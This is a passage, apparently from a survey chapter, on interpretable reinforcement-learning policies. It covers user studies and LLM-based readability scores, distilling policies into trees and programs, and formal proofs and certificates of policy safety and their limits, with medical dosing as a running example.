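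People were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly, so the diagram seems to have mattered little. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic helped. People were fastest and most accurate on their first attempts, perhaps because they got tired later or because the first questions involved fewer cars.

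*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports a similar study with prediction models instead of policies. Participants found decision trees easier to work through than logistic regression or neural networks, and they consistently failed on the largest networks. This suggests that people struggle with calculations of more than about 100 operations, although the networks' structure may have been the problem instead, because no participant saw a tree or regression that long.

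All these studies test whether people can follow a single decision. None asked participants to find a dangerous branch or to judge whether a policy was fit for use, which a hospital committee would have to do.

### Asking a language model to explain the program

User studies of programs are expensive because the participants must understand both programming and the task. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, replace the participants with copies of GPT-4:

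1. The first copy reads the program and a description of its programming language, then explains the program in everyday words.
2. The second copy checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first copy writes a new explanation.
3. The third copy reads the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and tries to write a program that does the same thing.
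4. The score measures how closely the new program's behaviour matches the original's. The third copy gets five attempts, and the best one counts.

Without the second step, the first copy could dictate the program line by line. It could even pass on a neural network by listing all its weights, even though such a list would not make the network readable.

Bashir and colleagues first tested the score on ten standard C programming tasks, such as computing factorials and sorting. Each task had a plain program and one that had won a contest for unreadable code. Every plain program scored 1 and every unreadable one scored 0. This is an easy test, since a language model can write a factorial program from little more than the name of the task.

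The second test used 20 programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. The researchers added lines of code that had no effect on play and measured how often the reconstructed program agreed with the original:

| Measure of agreement | Original program | 10 useless lines added | 23 useless lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
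| Same match result | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The scores fell as the programs became more cluttered. A different program drawn at random from the same set also chose the original's action 73 percent of the time, so with 23 useless lines, the explanation conveyed the program's actions no better than a random pick.

Bashir and colleagues warn that the score assumes a reader with the language model's knowledge, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. They also advise against using the score as a training target, because the system could learn to produce explanations that only another language model can use. The score also depends on the model. One stronger than GPT-4 might be unaffected by the useless lines, which would raise the score without making the program easier for people to read. Every unreadable program in these tests was made that way on purpose, so it is unclear whether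 the score can rank two ordinary programs.

### Timing 40,000 policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure readability without having anyone read the policies. They took neural policies that others had trained for 16 tasks and distilled them into about 40,000 simpler ones. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The simpler policies were linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. All but the linear formulas came in several sizes.

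Two quantities that a computer can measure served as proxies for human effort. The time the policy takes to compute an action represented the effort of following one decision, and the policy's size in bytes represented the effort of reading all of it.

The policies first had to be in the same form. Standard software packs a policy into a compact object and computes its actions with fast operations on whole lists of numbers, so large and small policies take almost the same time. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that does one calculation after another. For MountainCar, one unfolded linear policy amounts to the following, with the numbers rounded and the variables renamed:

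```
score_0 = 0.97 * position - 30.8 * speed + 0.58
score_1 = 22.6 * speed - 0.21 * position - 0.63
score_2 = 8.2 * speed - 0.76 * position + 0.05
choose the action with the highest score
```

Before unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same readability score regardless of size. This contradicts earlier user studies, in which people's judgments of trees varied with the trees' size. After unfolding, the scores reflected size.

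Trees were more readable than networks when the proxy was time, but when it was size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A balanced tree with 63 yes-or-no tests uses only six of them for each decision. A network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of four units and four outputs has 76 weights and constants, and it uses all of them every time. The network therefore takes more time to work out by hand, even though its printout is no longer than the tree's.

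Kohler and colleagues support their proxies by comparing them with the conclusions of earlier user studies, but they ran no user study of their own. Computing time is also an imperfect measure of human effort. A processor multiplies 30.8 by 0.042 about as quickly as it compares them, but a person takes much longer to multiply them.

### Separating the cost of readability from poor search

When a tree scores lower than a neural network, the difference is not necessarily the price of readability. The cost of readability is

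best return of any policy − best return of any policy in the readable class

The class of readable policies must be specific, such as "decision trees with at most three questions about these ten measurements". The performance lost by choosing only from this class can't be negative, because the best policy overall is at least as good as the best readable one.

Experiments rarely measure either of these best returns. They compare a network that someone trained with a readable policy that some algorithm found, and each may fall short of the best of its kind. The gap they observe is therefore

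cost of readability + shortfall of the readable policy − shortfall of the network

In an invented example, a hospital tests patients for two substances, and all four combinations of high and low are equally common. The large dose is right when exactly one substance is high, and the small dose is right otherwise. On the right dose 90 percent of patients survive, and on the wrong one 60 percent. A neural network learns this rule, so 90 percent of patients treated by it survive. A greedy tree algorithm adds a test only if that test is useful by itself. Neither is, so the algorithm produces a tree with no splits that gives everyone the large dose. That is right for half of the patients, so 75 percent survive, and the observed gap is 15 percentage points.

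The experiment gives the same scores whether the hospital accepts trees with up to three questions or only one, but the cause of the gap differs. If the hospital accepts three, the limit on questions doesn't reduce performance, because a tree can check A first and then B on both branches. The whole gap is due to poor search, and a better algorithm would close it. If the hospital accepts only one, no acceptable tree can save more than 75 percent, so the whole gap is due to the limit and a better algorithm would not help.

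The observed gap can also be negative. A readable policy can beat a network only if the network falls short of the best possible policy. If the network were badly trained and only 70 percent of its patients survived, the tree's advantage would come from that poor training, though it would appear to come from readability.

Exact search can separate the two causes. In the XOR task of Vos and Verwer, which has the same pattern as the invented example, VIPER scored 0.34 out of 1, but exact search found a perfect tree within the same depth limit. The limit therefore causes no performance loss, and the 0.66 shortfall is due to VIPER. The score of any tree within the limit gives an upper bound on the loss, and a proof that the tree is optimal makes the figure exact. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the exact search ran out of time, but VIPER's score of 0.80 shows that the loss is at most 0.20.

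Exact search can also be fast. It solved the small frozen lake within two seconds, while VIPER usually needed roughly 2,250 seconds per task, though much less on some tasks with short episodes. But exact search requires a complete model, which most experiments lack. The slower laps of the racing programs, for example, are only an observed gap, since nobody knows the fastest lap that a program in their language could achieve.

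### Trade-offs in experiments

For each task, Kohler and colleagues ran the best policy of each type on 100 new episodes. In LunarLander, a small neural network offered the best trade-off between return and readability, whether they measured readability by time or by size. In Pong, a tree offered the best trade-off.

In LunarLander, making policies more readable lowered their return only once they became very simple. In Pong, only fairly simple policies reached the winning score. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalize, as it does in other kinds of machine learning. But simplicity can't raise the best achievable return, so the more complex Pong policies must have scored below the best possible for their class.

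None of the readable policies solved Seaquest, where 180 measurements describe each state. Some solved Pong, which has 20, and the half-cheetah task, which has 17. Across all tasks, the number of measurements per state was the best predictor of how readable the good policies were.

The Seaquest gap was also observed in only a few runs of imitation learning with trees of limited size, so it doesn't prove that no readable policy can solve the game. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained trees that slightly outscored a conventional neural policy on Seaquest. These trees received ready-made relations between objects, such as distances and speeds. The two papers define success differently, but the comparison suggests that the choice of inputs matters as well as the choice of a tree.

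Performance can also decline gradually as policies become more readable. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, trees whose leaf formulas used one measurement scored 190 on Lunar Lander, just below the 200 that counts as success. With two measurements they scored 258, and with all eight they scored 301. Adding leaves helped only slightly.

The same paper tested policies on a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan. These are some of the results from ten test episodes:

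| Policy | Parameters | Average return | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 measurements per formula | 49 | 911 | 0 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 measurement per formula | 33 | 859 | 30 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 |

The 71,426 parameters gave the large network no advantage, and even the small network had a high return, so this task does not seem to need a large policy. The average return did not reflect differences in safety. The simpler tree had a return only 6 percent below the other tree's, but it made 30 unsafe lane changes, while the other tree made none.

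Some papers also report how often a distilled policy chooses the same action as the network, but this agreement rate can be a poor guide to the policy's return. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled a weak LunarLander network into a tree and into a logistic regression. The tree agreed with the network in 78 percent of states but earned only 46 percent of its return, while the regression agreed in 73 percent and earned 198 percent.

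### Problems where readability provably costs nothing

For some problems, mathematicians can prove that a readable class contains an optimal policy. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider an agent that moves up, down, left or right around rectangular obstacles to reach a goal. They prove that every such maze has an optimal policy in the form of a tree whose depth is at most of order

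log k + 2^d

where k is the number of obstacles and d the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, their method works as follows:

1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into straight lines across the maze, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangular cells, each either entirely free or entirely blocked.
2. Compute the shortest route to the goal from every point where two lines cross.
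3. From anywhere inside a free cell, add the distance to each of its four corners to that corner's distance from the goal. Go to the corner with the smallest total.

The proof shows that some shortest route always passes through one of these corners. This depends on the agent moving only horizontally and vertically, which makes all direct routes between two points in a free cell equally long. If the agent could move diagonally, going through a corner might be a detour.

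With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction. The tree finds the right cell by repeatedly halving the possibilities, which takes about eight questions per direction, then compares the corners with three more. A person could therefore work out a move in about 19 questions. But the lines create up to about 40,000 cells, and nobody will read a tree that covers them all. Kohler and colleagues object that the paper treats the policy as interpretable because it is a tree, without measuring its interpretability.

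The theorem also assumes a known map and predictable moves, except that every move may have the same probability of leaving the agent where it is. This delays every route in proportion to its length, so the shortest route is still the best. The theorem does not cover a slippery floor that can push the agent sideways into a hole. In that case, a longer route may be safer. The number of dimensions, d, also matters, because 2^d is 4 for two dimensions but 1,024 for ten.

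Mansour and colleagues suggest that choosing drug doses in intensive care resembles navigating a maze, with the maximum safe dose as an obstacle. But a patient's response to a dose is much less predictable than the result of a step in a maze, so the theorem does not show that a simple dosing tree would be optimal.

Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for programs with loops. Their gridworld is a square divided into regions that each allow movement only in certain directions. The agent must get from a fixed starting point to a target region in as few moves as possible, where a move is a straight line of any length within one region.

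In one example, the permitted directions make the agent spiral inward. The program is a single loop of four instructions, one for each boundary the agent crosses in a turn of the spiral. Each instruction specifies the next boundary and which end of it to aim for, and the loop repeats until the agent reaches the target. The program stays the same length however many turns the agent makes, whereas a list of every move would grow with each turn.

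Shabadi and colleagues prove that if the target is reachable, an optimal program exists whose size grows no faster than n⁴, where n is the number of regions. This rules out exponential growth, but n⁴ is already 10,000 for ten regions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a program that fits on a page. The theorem applies only to known two-dimensional maps with convex regions and moves whose outcomes are certain. In three dimensions, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the agent can reach the target.

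### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

A lower return may be worth accepting if reading the policy reveals faults that don't show in the score. Delfosse and colleagues found such a fault in a Pong policy. Their system lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, trains a small neural network on these relations and uses VIPER to distil it into a tree. Across nine Atari games, the trees scored about as well as or better than neural policies trained on screen images.

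The researchers traced one of the Pong tree's decisions and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent mostly did not use the ball's position. This worked because the computer opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

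To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of the tree and of the neural policies trained on images fell to the level of random play. The researchers had also made importance maps of the neural policies, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision. These maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the policies look sensible, but they didn't show how the policies used those objects.

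Delfosse and colleagues corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the agent's list of objects. The resulting agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. Someone had to decide that the opponent's position was unnecessary, and one could make the same change to a neural policy that receives named objects. The tree helped mainly with the diagnosis, and even there it only led the researchers to suspect the fault. They confirmed it by hiding the opponent.

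They found a different kind of fault in Kangaroo, where the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo. The game gives more points for punching monkeys, so the agents stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys. They had learned exactly what the reward encouraged, so a better learning algorithm would not have fixed the problem. With an extra reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo, the agent completed the level every time.

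### Rules about inputs that mean nothing

The Pong diagnosis was possible because the tree's inputs had meanings. Qian and colleagues distilled a policy for the game MsPacman into a tree whose inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In one state, the tree checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, then chooses action 7. Anyone can follow these steps, but they don't reveal whether MsPacman is running from a ghost or going after a pellet. The paper also includes a language model's explanation, which mostly restates which features were above or below their thresholds.

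Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to trace four states through a MsPacman tree and to rate their trust in it. Correct answers would show that people can compare numbers, but not that they understand how the agent plays. It is also unclear which tree they read, because the printed study questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, while the printed tree starts with feature 13. The printed trees also have a depth of only three, whereas the reported returns are for the full trees.

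The researchers acknowledge that the features lack meaning. In LunarLander, where the inputs are physical quantities, their method produced a tree that people can interpret. It first checks whether the craft is moving downwards faster than 0.05, and in the printed example it goes on to fire the main engine. An engineer can judge whether this response is sensible.

Meaningful inputs can also improve performance. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects from the inputs, their trees did worse in six of nine games. Neural policies given the same reduced inputs did clearly worse in only one, because a network can compute the relations itself.

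A readable rule needs named quantities as inputs. A hospital monitor already reports blood pressure this way, but a camera produces only pixels, so the objects in the image must first be identified. Delfosse and colleagues avoided this step by reading the objects' positions from the game's memory. If a neural network has to find the objects instead, a reader can check the rule but must trust that the network found them correctly.

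## Proving what a policy will do when the environment is known

A person reading a policy may notice a bad rule, but can rarely tell from reading alone whether every possible episode will go well. A computer can sometimes prove that every episode will, if we know how the environment responds to each action. This knowledge consists of the equations of motion for a robot, or the transition probabilities for an MDP.

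### Searching for a counterexample

An engineer can prove that something never happens by showing that there is no case in which it does. The engineer writes the policy as a set of constraints, adds the condition that the desired property is false, and gives everything to a logic solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all the constraints at once. Any values it finds are a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the property holds in every case, including those nobody would have thought to test.

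The invented intensive-care tree, for instance, gives the large dose only if blood pressure is below 65 and heart rate is above 110. Suppose a doctor wants to check that nobody with a heart rate below 100 gets the large dose. The solver searches for a patient with a blood pressure below 65 and a heart rate both above 110 and below 100. No such patient can exist, so the property holds. This proof requires no medical knowledge, because it concerns only a single decision, not what happens afterwards.

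For a property of whole episodes, the constraints must also describe the environment. Bastani and colleagues did this for their toy version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a ball in play. Five numbers describe the state: the ball's two coordinates, its speed in each direction, and the paddle's position. VIPER's tree for this game had played perfectly in tests, and the team wanted to prove that it never loses. They proceeded as follows:

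1. A game can go on forever, so they chose a claim about one bounce that can be applied again and again: a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen is back there within 40 steps. (The screen is 20 units high, and they assumed that the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step.)
2. They divided the states into regions in which the next state is a linear function of the present one. This works because the tree chooses the same action throughout a region and the ball moves in straight lines.
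3. For each of the 40 steps, they added the constraint "if the state is in region i, formula i gives the next state".
4. They added the opposite of the claim, namely that the ball starts in the upper half and does not return in time.
5. Z3, a widely used logic solver, searched for a game that satisfies all of this.

Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not make this mistake, but the team could not tell whether it made others.

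The researchers examined the counterexample and found two possible repairs. One adds a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in a region where the tree had taken a clearly bad one. The other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved in just under five seconds that the tree never loses. A hospital couldn't use the second kind of repair, because it changes the environment instead of the policy, and the hospital's environment is its patients.

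### The cart-pole and racing proofs

Bastani and colleagues also used Z3 on a cart-pole tree that has to keep the pole upright while the cart moves to the right. Because the equations for a swinging pole are nonlinear, they replaced them with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. They had no repeating claim like the one for Pong, so they checked only the first ten steps. Z3 completed this proof in 1.5 seconds.

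A full episode has 200 steps, so the proof does not cover most of it. *VESPA* (2026), a later method for verifying and adapting policies, confirms the result for ten steps but finds concrete unsafe states at later steps. Its own cart-pole proofs also end before step 200.

Verma and colleagues proved bounds on the racing program's commands without modelling the car. As long as the engine speed is between 0 and 1 and the track position is between −1 and 1, the acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03, and the steering command stays between −101.08 and 101.08. They note that these bounds are not very useful, because the simulator cuts off extreme commands. Most of the acceleration bound comes from the derivative term, which reaches that size only if the engine goes from full speed to zero, or the reverse, in a single step. A real engine can't do this, but the bound includes the case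 because the proof uses no model of the engine.

They obtained tighter bounds by assuming that the readings change slowly. If the last few engine-speed readings differ by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. Under a similar condition on track position, another program's steering command changes by less than 0.11.

### Why trees are easier to check than networks

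Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the Atari version of Pong, so they checked single decisions instead, computing how far the measurements in a given state can change before the tree chooses a different action. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a short list of conditions such as "ball height below 10", so this requires solving one small linear problem per leaf. For the tree with 769 nodes, the computation took just under 2.9 seconds per state.

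They compared this with Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, on a neural policy for the same game. Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the five states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. It also determined the distance only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

The difference comes from the number of cases. In a common type of network, each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so a solver may have to consider both possibilities for every unit. The racing network of Verma and colleagues had three layers of 600 units, which allows up to 2^1,800 combinations. They thought the verifiers of 2018 could not handle it, since researchers had tested Reluplex only on networks up to 300 units wide.

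Trees can also be hard to check, because the number of cases multiplies with each decision. The toy Pong tree has only 16 leaves, but 40 successive decisions can produce up to 16^40 sequences of leaves. A solver can check the tree in practice only if it rules out most of these sequences without examining them one by one.

Network verification is now an established field. Many tools compute upper and lower limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs, and split the region only where the limits are too loose. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest that runs all tools on the same hardware and compares their speed and the size of problem they can handle. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) still call the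 lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies a major barrier to deployment. They distinguish methods that check one step from methods that check many, and only the many-step methods can show how an episode will end.

### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers have a way to prove where a system will end up without following every path. They look for a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

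- It is zero at the goal.
- It is positive everywhere else in some region around the goal.
- It falls along every path that the policy produces there.

Suppose a controller halves a room's temperature error every minute. The squared error is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its value each minute. The proof takes one line of algebra and holds for every starting temperature, however long the controller runs.

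Bastani and colleagues looked for a Lyapunov function for cart-pole. They first found that neither the neural policy nor its tree was stable, meaning that it reliably brought the system to rest at the goal. Both had perfect scores because the reward required only that the pole stay up. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained a new tree, this time with a linear formula at each leaf, on a controller computed from the equations of motion.

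An optimization program then found a Lyapunov function in 3.9 seconds. The function proves stability at least from every state in which all four measurements are within 0.03 of zero, assuming a polynomial approximation of the equations is accurate. For comparison, the team tried dividing the space into small pieces and checking each one. After more than ten minutes, this had verified a region with only 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume.

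### When chance is involved

A patient can get worse under a good treatment, so no useful function of the patient's state will fall at every step. A supermartingale certificate requires only that the function not rise on average.

In an invented example, a patient's severity is a whole number from 0 to 4, where 0 is recovery and 4 is failure of the treatment. Under a given policy, severity goes down by one with probability 0.7 at each step and up by one with probability 0.3. The patient starts at 1, and the episode ends at 0 or 4. The certificate is (7/3)ˣ, where x is the severity:

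| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 1 | 2.33 | 5.44 | 12.70 | 29.64 |

The average value after one step from severity x is

0.7 × (7/3)ˣ⁻¹ + 0.3 × (7/3)ˣ⁺¹ = (7/3)ˣ × (0.3 + 0.7) = (7/3)ˣ

so the function stays constant on average. It starts at 2.33, and its average can therefore never exceed 2.33. If more than 7.9 percent of patients reached severity 4, they alone would push the average above that, since each contributes 29.64. The chance of failure is thus at most 2.33/29.64 = (3/7)³, or about 7.9 percent. Ville's inequality is the general form of this argument. It states that if a quantity is never negative and does not rise on average, its chance of ever reaching c times its starting value is at most 1/c.

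The exact chance of failure is about 4.7 percent. The bound is higher because it ignores the patients who recover, each of whom still contributes 1 to the average. Subtracting 1 from the certificate removes that contribution. The new function also stays constant on average, and it gives the exact answer, (2.33 − 1)/(29.64 − 1). Two valid certificates for the same policy can therefore give quite different bounds, and much of the research is about finding good certificates.

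A reader can check the certificate by computing the averages for severities 1, 2 and 3, without simulating patients or knowing how the function was found.

### Reaching a goal while avoiding disaster

People usually want a policy to achieve something as well as avoid harm. A reach-avoid certificate covers both. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, give the conditions for systems that change continuously. For a system that moves in steps, the corresponding conditions on a function V are:

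- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least β in every unsafe state.
- In all states that are neither unsafe nor part of the goal, the average value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount.

If V meets these conditions, then with probability at least 1 − 1/β the policy reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state. A 95 percent guarantee requires β = 20. The last condition rules out wandering forever, because V cannot go below zero and so cannot keep falling by a fixed amount.

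The function (7/3)ˣ fails the last condition because it stays level on average, but 2ˣ/2 meets all four. The value of 2ˣ/2 is 1 at the start and 8 at failure. From severity 1, its next value averages 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.95, and it also falls by 5 percent on average from severities 2 and 3. This proves that at least 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 percent, of patients recover. The true figure is about 95.3 percent.

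In *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) bound the chance of success directly, using a function that also depends on how many steps remain. They prove that the function never exceeds the true probability of succeeding in that time, first for zero steps, then for one, and so on. This lets them handle deadlines, such as recovery within ten days. They restrict the function to polynomials so that standard convex optimization can find it, along with a policy if needed.

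### Training a certificate and then checking it

With five states, a person can guess a certificate. For a robot with continuous measurements and nonlinear equations, researchers train a neural network to represent it. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues did this in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), which introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. Their method alternates between a learner and a verifier:

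1. The learner trains two networks, one for the policy and one for the certificate. At a sample of states, it penalizes them for violating the certificate's conditions.
2. The verifier checks the conditions everywhere, including between the samples. To do this, it divides the space into small cells and uses a limit on how fast the functions can change. If a condition holds at one point of a cell with enough to spare, it holds throughout the cell.
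3. If the check fails somewhere, the learner adds the problematic states to its sample and trains again.
4. The process stops when every cell passes or time runs out.

Nobody has to trust the training, because a badly trained certificate fails the check. The same method can verify an existing policy or adjust one that fails.

The number of cells is the main obstacle. Dividing each measurement into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for two measurements and 10 billion for five. Kong and colleagues say existing methods of this kind are mostly limited to low dimensions. Mazouz and colleagues say verifiers can handle only simple network architectures.

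### Building the conditions into training

Kong and colleagues remove the separate verifier. In each cell, their method computes the worst possible violation of each condition, and training reduces the sum of these violations. When the sum reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. During training, the method splits the cells with the worst violations. To limit the number of cells, it also merges neighbouring cells that comfortably meet the conditions.

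These are some of their results, all for a certified success probability of 95 percent:

| System | Dimensions | What the method had to find | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Certificate | 7 minutes |
| Artificial noisy system | 2 | Certificate | 14 seconds |
| Artificial noisy system | 3 | Certificate | 11 minutes |
| Artificial noisy system | 4 | Certificate | 71 minutes |
| Artificial noisy system | 5 | Certificate | 32 hours |
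| Pendulum | 2 | Policy and certificate | 5 minutes |
| Chaotic Lorenz system | 3 | Policy and certificate | 4 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | Policy and certificate | 23 hours |

An earlier method, which checks a policy only after training it, ran out of memory on the three-dimensional version of the artificial system. Even with the new method, going from two dimensions to five raised the number of cells from 607 to 342,208. The four learned policies, including those for the pendulum and the aircraft, succeeded every time in simulation, so the 95 percent guarantee is cautious.

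For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random samples. They train the certificate as usual, then adjust only the weights of its last layer so that the conditions hold at a million sampled states. This took 94 seconds for a ten-dimensional system and gave a success probability above 99.999 percent.

That figure has only a statistical guarantee. The method establishes with 99.9999999 percent confidence that the conditions fail in at most 0.013 percent of the space. If they fail anywhere, the bound on the success probability may be wrong. A rare drug reaction could fall in such a small region.

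### Value functions as certificates

A reinforcement learner already computes a value function over states. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that, with a suitable reward, this function can be turned into a certificate.

Suppose an agent reaches a goal and stays there, earning 1 at every step from then on, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value at the goal is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One step away it is 9, and two steps away it is 8.1. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, a function that falls as the agent approaches the goal. Abate and colleagues extend this to random movements and to more complicated requirements, such as visiting two places repeatedly while avoiding holes.

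Setting up this reward requires knowing which states the policy will never leave. A second design, which uses penalties as well as rewards, requires only the requirement itself. Both designs assume that the policy meets the requirement with probability 1, and both limit how long certain phases last on average.

The researchers tested eight requirements on a slippery 20 × 20 grid, each with one policy that always meets it and one that doesn't. All the certificates for the successful policies passed the check, and all those for the other policies failed. An independent tool confirmed that the failing policies met their requirements with probabilities between 2 and 83 percent. The researchers computed the values exactly from the known probabilities. They left for future work continuous spaces, where a network would have to approximate the values.

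This type of certificate covers only goals that are met with probability 1, which excludes most medical goals. In the severity example, treatment fails for 4.7 percent of patients, so no such certificate exists for recovery without failure.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, allow for lower probabilities. They define a value whose exact solution gives a lower bound on the chance of reaching the goal safely. Discounting makes this bound loose when success takes a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always reaches the goal after 100 steps gets a bound of 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 percent. They therefore use a corrected value to guide training, but the proof covers only the uncorrected one and assumes its exact solution, which a trained network only approximates.

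### Certificates for a range of environments

In practice, people may know only that the chance of improving is between 0.6 and 0.7. A certificate can account for this uncertainty by treating the chance that severity goes down as a variable, p. The function (p/(1 − p))ˣ stays constant on average for every p. At p = 0.6, it bounds the chance of failure by (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. The bound is lower for every higher p, so 30 percent is valid for the whole range.

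*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) automates the search for such functions. It treats each unknown number as an extra state variable that never changes, then uses a solver to find a polynomial certificate and a policy. In the test case, a point moves along a line with a constant drift and random disturbances, and both the drift and the strength of the disturbances are unknown. The point starts between 2 and 3 and must reach 90 with a probability of at least 0.9.

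The algorithm divides the range of these numbers into boxes. For some boxes it proves that a policy can meet the target, and for others it proves that every policy fails at least 10 percent of the time. The rest remain undecided. With the faster of two solvers, it settled at least 85 percent of the range in 83 to 144 seconds. In one of the three versions of the problem, it could not settle 87.5 percent within the 900 seconds allowed.

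The policy in these proofs is a formula that contains the unknown numbers, so anyone using it must still measure them. For a patient, this would mean finding out how strongly that person responds to the drug before choosing the dose.

### Monitoring a certificate while the system runs

If the model is wrong, the real system may violate the certificate's conditions. A single step can't reveal this, because even a valid certificate's value sometimes rises by chance. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an imaginary betting game to collect evidence over many steps.

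In their example, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01, but a quarter of the time it slips back by the same distance. Its distance from the target is a certificate because this distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on slips. With a stake of 0.4, each slip multiplies its wealth by 1.3 and each forward step by 0.9. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, as the model assumes, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1, so the wealth isn't expected to grow. If a steep slope makes the robot slip half of the time, the average factor is 1.1, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 40 steps.

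The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. While the certificate is valid, the wealth does not rise on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however long the run lasts. The monitor can change its stake as observations come in. One version predicts the next score mainly from earlier observations in similar states, which helps when the certificate fails in only part of the state space.

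Smaller violations take much longer to detect. In a simulated building with an 8 percent heating loss, this version raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. With a 12 percent loss, the median was 732. Two versions that did not use the similarity between states detected neither fault in any run. When a different controller lost 5 percent of its strength, every version missed the violation in more than half of the runs. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the model is right.

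These delays would matter in medicine. With hourly measurements, 732 observations take a month, and many patients would have left intensive care by then. A monitor could carry its wealth from one patient to the next, but it would detect a faulty model only after the policy had treated many people.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof of this kind shows that, if the model is correct, a fixed policy has a certain property from certain starting states. It covers every possible episode in the model. The solver can't determine whether the model describes reality or whether the property is the right one.

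In the severity example, a small error in the model can invalidate the guarantee. If the real chance of improving is 0.6 instead of 0.7, treatment fails for 12.3 percent of patients, which exceeds the certified maximum of 7.9 percent.

The guarantee can fail even if the average is right. Suppose half of the patients respond well and improve with probability 0.9 at each step, while the other half improve with probability 0.5. The average for new patients is 0.7, which matches the model. But 0.1 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second reach severity 4, about 12.6 percent overall. The model assumes that only present severity matters, but a patient who has already got worse probably belongs to the group that responds poorly, and is likely to get worse again.

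This is why the proofs suit machines better than people. Bastani and colleagues point out that equations of motion are available for most real robots, and engineers can test them as often as they like. No comparable equations exist for how a patient responds to a drug or how a student learns from an exercise, so someone has to estimate the probabilities from incomplete records. Kong and colleagues' hard guarantees also cover at most five dimensions, while a real patient has dozens of measurements.

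The proof can also be about the wrong property. The cart-pole policies had perfect scores but weren't stable, because nobody had asked for stability. A school could correctly prove that 95 percent of its students will pass a test if it drills them on the test's questions, but this wouldn't show that they understand the subject. Similarly, a bound on reaching severity 4 doesn't cover side effects that aren't part of the severity score.

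Most of these problems don't arise when proving properties of single decisions, because those properties depend only on the policy. How many patients survive also depends on the patients, so without a reliable model of them, any guarantee about survival has to come from data.

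## Certificates issued while the policy is still learning

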